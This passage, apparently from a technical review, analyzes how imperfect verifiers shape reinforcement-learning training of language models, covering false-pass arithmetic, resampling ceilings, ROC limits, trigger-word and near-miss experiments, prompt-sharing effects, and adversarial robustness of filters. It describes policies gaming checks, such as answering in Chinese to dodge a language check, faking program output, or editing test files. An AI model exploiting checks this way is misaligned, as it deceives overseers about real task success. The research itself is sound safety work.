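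Some evidence from computer code points the other way. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, asked models to follow style rules on naming, comments and length while solving short programming tasks. Programs that passed the basic tests but failed a more thorough test suite broke these rules more often than correct programs did, for every model and measure they tried. A gated score for style would therefore lower the bad share at first. But nobody had trained these models against that score, and a policy trained against it might learn to write well-styled programs with the same hidden faults.

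### Hard prompts

If good outputs are rare enough, most passing outputs will be bad even when bad outputs don't score higher. Suppose that on some prompt the reference model has a probability of 0.00001 of producing a good output that passes and 0.0001 of producing a bad one that passes. The check is strict, since it passes only about one bad output in 10,000. Even so, bad passes outnumber good ones by ten to one, so about 91% of passing outputs are bad before any second score is applied.

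The reference model passes on this prompt about once in 9,000 outputs, so at first the bad passes hardly matter. An ideal policy with a small enough β passes nearly every time, and 91% of its outputs are bad. In a GRPO run, the first pass would probably be the only one in its group, so it would be reinforced as strongly as possible, and there is a 10 in 11 chance that it would be a false pass.

The same effect appears at more ordinary levels of difficulty. The next table keeps the original example's 1% false-pass rate and 98% pass rate for good outputs, and changes only how often the reference model is right.

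| Probability that an output is good | Bad share of passes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 8.4% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

About half of the passes are bad when the model's success rate equals the false-pass rate. Developers often most want the policy to learn from hard prompts, so the useful figure is the bad share on those prompts, calculated from the success rate there. An average over the whole training set mostly reflects easy prompts.

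### Why the false-pass rate does not stay fixed

The table assumes that the false-pass rate is the same on every prompt and for every model. When errors are systematic, it is not even the same before and after training. The ideal policy for a pass/fail reward multiplies the probability of bad outputs that pass by e<sup>1/β</sup> relative to bad outputs that fail, which changes the false-pass rate from f to

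$$f' = \frac{f\,e^{1/\beta}}{f\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - f}$$

A false-pass rate of 1% becomes 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. This happens even in the harmless case, where at β = 0.2 the share of all outputs that are bad falls from 10% to 0.19% and the bad share of passes stays at 0.11%. The false-pass rate rises because the policy has stopped producing the bad outputs that the check catches, so most of those left are ones it misses. A rate near 100% during training therefore does not prove harm.

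Random errors, unlike systematic ones, leave the false-pass rate at 1%. Every bad output has an expected reward of 0.01 and every good one 0.98, so the bad share of passes falls to about 0.001% at β = 0.2. A gate also works much better against random errors, because a bad output with a perfect score of 1 still has an expected reward of only 0.01.

Real errors are often systematic. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 set, with eight language models acting as judges. On average, a judge accepted 51% of the wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently, at most about 15% of the wrong answers would have passed six or more judges, but a third did.

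The false-pass rate also depends on which model produces the outputs. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks with fixed tests, Iyengar found that the basic tests passed 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small and weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, a much stronger one. Across 17 models, the false-pass rate was strongly correlated with the model's accuracy, apparently because stronger models make subtler mistakes. A policy that improves during training may likewise have a higher false-pass rate than the model the developer used to test the check.

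This is compatible with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that weaker models produce more false positives on the same tasks. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, whereas Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass. If GPT-4o got 87% of its programs right and Vicuna-7B got 10% right, about 4% of GPT-4o's passing programs would be wrong, compared with about 12% of Vicuna-7B's, even though GPT-4o's wrong programs pass far more often.

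When a check produces a score, re-tuning its threshold can remove the effect, but a fixed test suite has no threshold to re-tune. Iyengar compared two Llama models of different sizes using 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19. After he set the threshold separately for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true under only 9.

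### A ceiling on searching for a pass

A developer can also use a check without any training, by drawing outputs until one passes and returning that one. Stroebl and colleagues proved that the accuracy of this procedure, called resampling, has a ceiling below 100% whenever the check has false passes. The attempts are independent, so the first output to pass is a random draw from the reference model's passing outputs, no matter how many failures came before it. It is bad with a probability equal to the bad share of passes. Write b for that share and v for the probability that an output passes. Iyengar gives the chance of returning a good output within N attempts as

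$$(1 - b)\left(1 - (1 - v)^N\right)$$

More attempts bring the second factor closer to 1 and leave the first unchanged. On the hard prompt above, 10,000 attempts give a 6.1% chance of a good output, and no number of attempts can give more than 9.1%.

The ceiling matters for training as well as resampling. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the ideal policy for a pass/fail reward approaches the results of resampling as β goes to zero, so resampling data can help predict what training against the same check would do. Developers also build training sets directly from outputs that pass, and Stroebl and colleagues warn that these sets will include false passes.

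To measure the ceiling, Stroebl and colleagues drew at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+ from most of their models. Both benchmarks add many hidden tests to an older set of programming tasks. The original tests served as the check, and the full set of tests served as the standard of correctness. Many of the weaker models had a ceiling below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling would have let them match it. Most of the gap came from tasks whose original tests were poor.

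The data also show a version of the hard-prompt problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the tasks were easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest were hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests passed every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. At these rates, 3.6% of passes on easy tasks are bad, compared with 63% on hard ones. Of the programs that pass on the first attempt, 16% are bad. After a failed attempt, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, so 42% of the programs that pass on the second attempt are bad. If the search continues until every task has a pass, 28% of the final answers are bad.

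When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a false pass at four times the benefit of a correct answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models they tested, even assuming computation was free.

Mukherjee and colleagues look at the same ceiling as the policy's permitted drift increases. They compare a policy guided by the imperfect check with the best policy that a perfect check could produce under the same limit. While the limit is tight, the gap between the two grows with each relaxation, because a perfect check makes better use of the extra drift. After the perfect-check policy reaches 100% good outputs, the gap may narrow if the imperfect check is accurate enough. It then levels off at

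$$(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{p\,(t - f)}{v}\right)$$

which is another way of writing the bad share of passes. With the numbers of the original example it comes to 0.11%. Any drift beyond that point leaves the gap as it is.

### Why common accuracy figures miss the part that matters

Many checks compute a score and pass the outputs above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false-pass rate f, but it also lowers t, the share of good outputs that pass. The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots t against f for every possible threshold. A developer who can generate more attempts can set a stricter threshold, which moves the check towards the end of the curve where both rates are close to zero.

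Dorner and colleagues prove that the slope of the curve in that corner determines how far search can go. Call the slope k. It is the ratio of t to f as both shrink to nothing, and the accuracy of resampling approaches

$$\frac{k\,p}{k\,p + (1-p)}$$

If the model is right 10% of the time, a slope of 9 limits accuracy to 50%, and reaching 90% requires a slope of 81. This limit doesn't apply if the check scores some good outputs above every bad one, because a strict enough threshold then gives perfect accuracy. Best-of-n approaches the same limit as n grows.

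The usual summary of a ROC curve is the area under it (AUROC), the probability that a random good output scores higher than a random bad one. It describes the whole curve, and the corner contributes almost nothing to it. Compare a perfect check, whose AUROC is 1, with a check that is identical except that it gives its highest scores to 0.1% of bad outputs. The flawed check has an AUROC of 0.999. If the model is right half the time, best-of-n gives these accuracies:

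| Outputs drawn (n) | Perfect check | Flawed check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.7% |

The two checks look alike with ten draws, but with 10,000 the flawed one almost always selects a bad output. Dorner and colleagues show that AUROC and the model's success rate together determine the accuracy of best-of-2, but AUROC is much less informative about selection from many draws.

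Real judges differ less dramatically. Dorner and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, answer the questions in GSM8K and used larger models from the same family to score the answers. The 4-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter judges gave the same accuracy with few samples, but a noticeable gap opened as the number of samples grew. Iyengar tested choosing the answer with the highest score from Weaver, a system that combines many weak judges and reward models. The chosen answer was right on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, but on only about 43% of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Accepting an answer based on a single judge's verdict did better on GPQA, at 46% to 49%.

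Overall accuracy has a similar weakness for checks with a fixed threshold. Suppose one check passes 97% of good outputs and no bad ones, while another passes every good output and 3% of bad ones. Both are right 98.5% of the time on a test set that is half good and half bad. They also have the same *Youden's index*, t − f, another common summary. But on a prompt where 1% of outputs are good, 75% of the outputs the second check passes are bad, compared with none for the first.

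A larger test set helps, but few of its outputs will fall in the relevant corner of the curve. A sample of 1,000 bad outputs would contain, on average, one that the flawed check scores too highly, and has a 37% chance of containing none. A developer also can't run a light search and extend the trend to a heavier one. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any best-of-n results up to a given n, if the true limit is below 100%, there are other checks that would have produced nearly the same results but whose accuracy goes to zero or to 100% as the search continues.

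## Which of the check's errors training reinforces

Published experiments differ on how much a check's errors harm training, mostly because they involve different kinds of error. In some, training goes well even though the check gets a fifth of its verdicts wrong. The errors in these experiments are mainly random, so the policy can't learn to trigger them. In others, training with a check that made very few mistakes at the start leaves the model unable to do its task. These failures come from systematic errors, which the policy can learn to trigger.

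### Random errors and the speed of learning

When errors are random, a good output earns t on average and a bad one earns f, the probabilities that each will pass. The difference is Youden's index from the previous section:

$$J = t - f = 1 - \text{false-pass rate} - \text{false-rejection rate}$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only this difference affects learning. Rad and colleagues work out how fast the policy improves on a single prompt. Write p for the probability of a good output, η for the learning rate and σ for the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of good output and one kind of bad, p changes at the rate

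$$\dot{p} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction in which the policy changes. If J is above zero, the policy keeps improving until all its outputs are good. At zero it drifts, and below zero it gets steadily worse. The size of J affects only the speed of the change, and Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

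The standard deviation σ also depends on the errors, so the slowdown varies during training. If the check rejects a quarter of good outputs and passes a quarter of bad ones, J is 0.5. The policy then learns at half the speed it would with a perfect check when half its outputs are good, and at a third of that speed when 90% are good. False rejections are the main cause of this late slowdown. Each time the policy halves its remaining errors, the total number of training steps grows by a factor of about 1.4 with a perfect check, but eventually by a factor of two if the check makes any random false rejections.

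To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table gives its accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

| J | False-pass rate | False-rejection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
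| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row, and the size of the change fits fairly well in the two rows with J = 0.3. At the starting accuracy, the formula gives 52% of the normal speed when all the errors are false rejections, and the model gained 40% as much as it did with a perfect check. When all the errors are false passes, the formula gives 23% and the model gained 22% as much. The fit is worse for J = 0.7, where the formula also gives 52% but the model gained 73% as much. The runs were too short to test the prediction that noisy training ends up at the same accuracy.

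That prediction also requires training without a KL penalty. With random errors, the ideal policy from the previous section multiplies the odds of a good output by e<sup>J/β</sup>. If β is 0.1 and 12.8% of the policy's outputs are good at the start, training raises that share to 99.97% with a perfect check but only to 75% with J = 0.3. The errors weaken the reward but not the penalty, so the policy stays closer to where it started.

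### How much noise training runs have tolerated

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. Each time a problem came up, they reversed, with some probability, every test result for all 16 outputs in the group. The model passed 49% of tests before training and 89.0% after training with correct test results. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the final score by less than 1 percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by 2.0. These are averages over three to six runs, and the 95% confidence interval at 20% includes losses of up to 2.9 points. At 40%, the best score during training fell by 8.3 points, and at 50% by 30.1.

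Reversing every result in a group is a mild form of noise that changes the sign of each advantage but not its size. If 20% of groups are reversed, the policy gets the correct update 80% of the time and its exact opposite 20% of the time, so the average update is 60% of the correct one, which is also the value of J.

The same error rate probably does more harm when it affects outputs separately than when it affects whole groups, because errors on individual outputs disrupt the comparisons within a group. If all 16 outputs in a group are correct and the check fails one of them, that output gets an advantage of −3.87, when every advantage should have been zero. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues with a 10% error rate, reversing the results for whole groups gave a best score of 89.1%, compared with 86.4% for reversing individual outputs and 85.4% for reversing individual test results. The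 last two figures are each based on only two runs.

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reversed the rewards on a share of the questions in mathematics training. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions reversed, and to 75.85% with none reversed. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and learning should in theory only slow down. Gupta and Joshi also cite *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025), in which independent flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points depending on the model, although part of that loss may come from the training setup. So training can fail even when J is positive and the errors are random.

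Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge it was 70.4%, and the true score later fell while the judge's reward kept rising. They did only one training run with each judge, and the judges differed in more than their error rates. But a judge's errors depend on its input, so the policy may be able to learn what triggers them.

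### The arithmetic experiment

Egashira and colleagues built checks with known systematic errors to see how those errors would affect the policy. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Exact comparison with the right answer served as the ground truth. They trained two base models (models without instruction training), Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. Each step used four outputs for each of 64 new questions.

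The table gives each model's accuracy on another 500 questions, counting one attempt per question. The near-miss checks accept an answer if it differs from the correct answer by less than the stated percentage.

| Error in the check | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
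| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a certain formula notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack that notation | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Passes near misses within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes near misses within 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
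| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three kinds of harm. In a *delay*, the policy learns more slowly but eventually reaches a similar accuracy. In a *plateau*, accuracy levels off well below what a correct check would give. In a *collapse*, accuracy falls during training, often to almost zero.

Both the random errors and the systematic false rejections delayed training. Even the check that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed it, because the policies found ways around the check. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that interfered with the language-detection software. A false rejection can do lasting harm if the policy has no way around it. For example, a check that rejects every answer in some subject area gives the policy nothing to learn from in that area.

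The systematic false passes caused plateaus and collapses. With the near-miss checks, the false-pass rate soon approached 100%, so most advantages were zero and learning stalled. The formula for J describes this stage well because these checks pass every correct answer, which makes J equal to 1 − f, and this approaches zero as f approaches 1. But J can't fall below zero for such a check, so the formula can't predict a collapse. The check that accepted "python" had a very low false-pass rate at first and still ruined both models, while random errors on half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's score by only 3.4 points.

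The two trigger words had such different effects because the policy learned a different style of answer with each. The policy trained with "Certainly" opened its answers with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. The policy trained with "python" wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output. For the sum above, it gave about −33.05, when the right answer is 79.637. It learned the whole style of answer in which "python" usually appears, although it could have done the arithmetic as before and added the word somewhere.

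The near-miss check also shows that a smaller error can do more harm than a larger one. Egashira and colleagues cut the accepted range in half, keeping only the part on one side of the right answer. The new check accepted only some of the wrong answers that the old one had accepted, so its initial false-pass rate was lower. The false-pass rate again rose to nearly 100%, and accuracy ended lower than with the symmetric range, especially for OLMo. A likely reason is that a policy aiming for the middle of the symmetric range is still aiming at the right answer, while a policy trained with the one-sided range learns to overestimate or underestimate.

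The main results held across three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, but the outcome also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that error did not harm it. With the near-miss checks, however, it collapsed, whereas the base models had only plateaued. It avoided collapse only when the accepted range was narrowed to 0.01%.

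### Predicting the outcome from two measurements

To explain why some triggers cause a plateau and others a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a pattern. For every output they calculate the GRPO advantage A\* that it would get from a perfect check. They then average A\* over the set S of outputs that contain the pattern:

$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} A^*(y)$$

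C is positive if outputs with the pattern are more often correct than other outputs for the same question, and negative if they are less often correct. In the earlier group of 16, the 4 correct outputs each have an advantage of +1.73 and the rest have −0.58. If three outputs contain the pattern and two of those are correct, C is +0.96. If all three are wrong, C is −0.58.

They tested this measure on OLMo3-7B using three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of its outputs before training. In each of 51 runs, the check accepted any output that contained one chosen phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

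| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or rare. They tend to appear in correct work, so they spread as the policy improves, until nearly every response passes. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common. The policy trained with "reason step by" ended up repeating the prompt's instructions without answering the question. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared and did little harm. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage as "reason step by" but was half as common, and the policy stopped using it.

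All these phrases appeared in at least 5% of outputs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a trigger that appears once in 10,000 outputs. The measure is an average over the model's outputs before training, and both the measure and the phrases' frequency can change as training changes the policy.

Two further experiments show that a trigger also has to be reliable and easy to produce. When Egashira and colleagues made the "python" trigger work only 80% of the time, training no longer fully collapsed. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally, probably because correct arithmetic then earned more reward than the trigger. In the other experiment, the check accepted any output whose length fell in a certain interval, and the false-pass rate stayed below 30% for most intervals. It was highest for intervals near 300, about the length that correct answers settled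 at anyway.

### How the bad share of passes grows

The ideal policy of the previous section keeps the bad share of passes constant on each prompt, but gradient training can raise or lower it. Moya and colleagues derive an equation for this change, assuming exact gradient steps, a fixed check with no false rejections, and no KL penalty. They divide outputs into good outputs (G), false passes (H) and rejected outputs (N). As before, v is the probability that an output passes and b is the bad share of passes.

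1. **Use log-odds.** Let z = ln(b/(1 − b)). This equals ln Pr(H) − ln Pr(G), and it rises exactly when the bad share rises.
2. **Find each group's direction.** For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability with respect to the model's parameters. A small step along s<sub>G</sub> makes good outputs more probable, and a step along s<sub>H</sub> does the same for false passes.
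3. **Find the direction of training.** Training follows the gradient of v. A share 1 − b of passes is good and a share b is bad, so this gradient is v[(1 − b)s<sub>G</sub> + b s<sub>H</sub>]. Because the three probabilities always sum to 1, it also equals v(1 − v)[(s<sub>G</sub> − s<sub>N</sub>) + b(s<sub>H</sub> − s<sub>G</sub>)].
4. **Combine them.** The change in z is the dot product of s<sub>H</sub> − s<sub>G</sub> with the direction of training:

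$$\dot{z} = v(1-v)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}} + \underbrace{b\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big]$$

*Hack bias* is never negative. False passes make up a share b of the rewarded outputs, so they receive that share of the reinforcement, which gets stronger as they become more common.

*Correctness-to-hack leakage* is positive when the changes that favor good outputs over rejected ones also favor false passes over good outputs. For example, a policy starting to learn arithmetic might turn wild guesses into near misses that the check accepts faster than it turns them into exact answers. When leakage is negative, learning the task favors good outputs over false passes. The bad share grows whenever the sum of the two terms is positive.

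The simplest possible policy has one adjustable number for each of the three kinds of output and turns these numbers into probabilities in the usual way, with a softmax. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2b, so

$$\dot{z} = v(1-v)(2b-1)$$

The bad share shrinks if it starts below 50% and grows if it starts above. Li and colleagues derive the same tendency for any two outputs that earn equal rewards. The more common output gains share from the other because the policy produces it, and so reinforces it, more often. This helps explain why initial frequency mattered so much for phrases with a negative conditional advantage. It also makes hard prompts more dangerous, since false passes are more likely to outnumber good outputs on them.

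In a real model, the outputs share parameters, so leakage can take other values. If ‖s<sub>H</sub> − s<sub>G</sub>‖² is 2 and leakage is −0.5, the bad share grows once it passes 25%. If leakage is positive, the bad share grows from any starting value.

A policy can get better at the task even as its bad share grows. If the pass rate rises from 30% to 60% while the bad share rises from 10% to 20%, good outputs increase from 27% to 48% of the total. Moya and colleagues show that correctness falls only when the loss from the shift towards false passes exceeds the gain from the higher pass rate. The equation describes a single moment, and all its terms change during training. Calculating them requires knowing which passing outputs are bad.

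The three-outcome policy does not fully explain the collapse with "reason step by". At the start, 12.8% of outputs contained that phrase and 16.2% were correct, so false passes made up at most 44% of all passes. False passes could still have been the majority of passes on the harder questions, and behavior learned on one question can carry over to others.

### Errors that work on many prompts

Li and colleagues studied this carry-over with their 64 multiplication problems, a setting small enough that they could calculate the probability of every answer. Each problem multiplied two digits from 2 to 9, and the policy was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that chose among 100 two-digit answers. For each prompt, the check accepted the right answer and one wrong one, so the static false-pass rate was the same in every run. The runs differed in how many prompts shared the same accepted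 wrong answer, from one to all 64.

Before training, the policy was right 44% of the time, and wrong answers made up 12.8% of passes, averaged over prompts. When each wrong answer could pass on only one prompt, training reduced that share to 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97.4%. When one wrong answer could pass on all 64 prompts, training raised the share to 16.0% and accuracy to 84.0%.

The difference comes from sharing parameters across prompts. On a prompt where the check accepts the wrong answer, that answer has an above-average reward, so training makes it more probable. On a prompt where the check rejects it, training makes it less probable. Both changes affect the same parameters. Suppose that the pass rate on every prompt is v, and that a share u of the times the policy gives this wrong answer fall on prompts that accept it. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the answer's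 advantage is 1 − v where it passes and −v where it fails. The average is

$$u(1-v) - (1-u)v = u - v$$

When the model's pass rate is 50%, an answer that passes 75% of the time gets a net push upward, and one that passes 25% of the time gets a net push downward. Once the model's pass rate reaches 90%, the first answer also gets a net push downward. An error can therefore spread early in training and shrink later, but an error that passes the check on every prompt never gets a net push downward.

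The full version weights each prompt by how strongly an update on that prompt affects the same answer on other prompts. Whether training reinforces a wrong answer depends on where the policy produces it, which may not match the number of prompts on which the check accepts it. When Li and colleagues started from a model that gave the wrong answer almost equally often on every prompt, training suppressed it in every case except the one where the check accepted it on all 64 prompts.

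To confirm that sharing was the cause, they gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer. The number of prompts on which the check accepted the wrong answer then made no difference. Even when the check accepted the same wrong answer on every prompt, the copies reached 95.9% accuracy. In another set of runs, they varied the false-pass rate and the number of prompts that shared an error, each over an eightfold range. The number of prompts explained 43% of the variation in how the log-odds of wrong to right answers changed, and the false-pass rate explained 12%.

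The results also depend heavily on the training settings. Those above come from training with Adam, a common optimizer, at the learning rate that a developer without access to the true answers would have chosen. The table shows the change in the bad share, in percentage points, for some other settings.

| Training method | Wrong answer works on 1 prompt | Wrong answer works on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
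| Adam, learning rate 3 times higher | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| Adam, learning rate 10 times higher | +21.0 | +86.9 |
| GRPO with groups of 8 | −9.8 | +62.3 |
| Plain gradient descent | −7.7 | +86.7 |

The bad share rose more for the widely accepted error in every row, but the highest Adam learning rate amplified both kinds of error. Chance also affected the results. In the ten original runs with an error that worked on every prompt, the final bad share ranged from 2% to 56%, and the median was slightly below the starting value.

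The u − v rule is only a rough guide. It covers one way prompts affect each other, and Li and colleagues found that the remaining effects were about as large. The fuller formula behind the rule predicted the right direction for 70% of individual prompts. The errors were also planted in a tiny model, where a shared error was always the same two-digit answer. In a real language model, a shared error might be a general habit, such as writing code that handles only the tested inputs. Nobody has measured u for such a model.

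Even so, the result suggests why studies of real checks disagree. The gaps in a set of program tests often differ from task to task, so a trick that works on one task fails on most others. Editing the test file works on every task, as "Certainly" and "python" did in the arithmetic experiment. Li and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and it fits the pattern Gupta and Joshi found in 58 studies, where the outcome depended more on whether the policy could exploit an error than on how often the error occurred.

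### Sorting a known error

A developer who finds an error in a check can use these results to judge how dangerous the error is. The steps below apply to false passes and require audit labels on a sample of the policy's outputs.

1. **Is it systematic?** Look for a property that the false passes have in common, write new bad outputs with that property, and submit them several times. If they pass no more often than other bad outputs, the error is probably random. In that case, estimate J, separately for hard prompts if possible. A J well above zero usually means slower training, and a J near or below zero means that more training will not help.
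2. **Can the policy produce it?** Sample from the policy at the temperature used in training and look for the property. If it never appears in n outputs, its average frequency is probably below 3/n. As the earlier calculations showed, this may still be high enough for a long training run to find it.
3. **How often does the policy already produce it?** Compare its frequency with that of good passing outputs on the same prompts, starting with the hardest. If false passes are already the majority on a prompt, they are likely to gain ground there.
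4. **Does it help or hurt the real task?** Calculate the conditional advantage from several outputs per prompt. A positive value suggests a plateau. A negative value suggests a collapse if the property is common. If it is rare, it may die out, but its frequency needs measuring again as the policy changes.
5. **On how many prompts does it work?** Take the outputs that have the property and find the share that the check accepts. If this share is higher than the policy's overall pass rate, the error will probably spread from prompt to prompt. If it is lower, training will probably suppress the error, unless the learning rate is too high. An error that works on every prompt should be fixed first, even if a narrower one currently accounts for more false passes.

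## Searching for the check's errors before training

A developer can sort only the errors that somebody has found, and the dangerous ones may be too rare to appear in an ordinary test sample. Researchers have long searched for such errors in image classifiers by looking for *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. For instance, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda can make a classifier label it a poodle. This research shows that errors can be easy to find even when the error rate is low, and that a weak search can make a bad classifier look sound.

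### The distance to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compare random changes to an image with the smallest change that causes an error. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image, and the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. If a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

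$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Only one component of the noise matters here, the one that points straight at the boundary. Its standard deviation is σ no matter how many pixels the image has, so it exceeds d with probability Φ(−d/σ). Setting this probability equal to μ and solving for d gives the formula.

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so a typical noise vector has length σ√150,528, or about 388σ. The table compares that length with the distance to the nearest error.

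| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error | Typical noise is longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33σ | 167 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 126 |
| One in 10,000 | 3.72σ | 104 |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 82 |

Making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles the distance to the nearest one. An attacker can direct the whole change toward that error, instead of spreading it over 150,528 directions as random noise does.

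Real boundaries are not flat, but Ford and colleagues found that most test images came close to the formula's prediction for several neural networks. One classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024. A theorem about Gaussian distributions also limits the typical distance to an error for boundaries of any shape. If the error rate in noise is at least μ, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(μ).

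This calculation does not apply directly to text, because text is made of discrete tokens and so has no σ and no arbitrarily small changes. The calculation also assumes that a slight change to the input leaves the right label the same, but adding the word "not" can turn a good answer into a bad one. The nearest equivalent for text is the earlier KL calculation, which doesn't require a distance between outputs. In that calculation too, a large cut in the average error rate makes the error only moderately harder to reach.

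### Defenses that passed their authors' tests

Many researchers have tried to build classifiers without nearby errors, and most tested their own defenses by attacking them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine such defenses from one machine-learning conference. The usual attack follows the gradient of the classifier's loss, which shows how to change the input to increase the loss most. Seven of the nine defenses made this gradient useless without removing the errors. The paper broke six of these completely and the other partly, using attacks that worked around the problem. The claims held up for one of the remaining two defenses, which trained the classifier on adversarial examples, though its accuracy under attack was only 47%.

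Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that an attack is failing because of its own weakness. Two examples are that random sampling finds errors the gradient attack misses, and that allowing larger changes does not make the attack succeed more often. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defense was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out that the signs do not cover every case, so their absence does not prove that a defense is sound.

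By 2020, nearly all newly published defenses came with tests against *adaptive attacks*, which are designed for the particular defense being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defenses from leading conferences and got around all of them. One had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack. Its gradient was erratic, so the researchers averaged it over 20,000 random points near each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Another defense, a detector, reportedly caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. It caught none after the researchers gave the altered images internal scores similar to those of ordinary images.

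No single attack worked on all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A standard set of probes can prove that a check has an error, but if the probes find none, the check may still have errors that different probes would find.

### The 2022 injury filter

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried to build a text filter that almost never failed. A language model continued short story excerpts by one sentence, and a classifier was meant to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt. After training the classifier on labeled excerpts, they attacked it in three rounds and retrained it on what they found. First, contractors wrote texts in which a character got hurt but which the classifier still passed. GPT-3, an early large language model, then paraphrased these texts. In the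 last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words influencing the classifier and suggested replacements.

The threshold was strict enough to reject about a quarter of harmless texts, though human raters judged the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. On a fresh test set, the final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious texts, a false-pass rate of 0.08%. But the classifier had also missed 2 of 2,447 before any adversarial training. What changed was the average time contractors needed to find an injurious text that passed:

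| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
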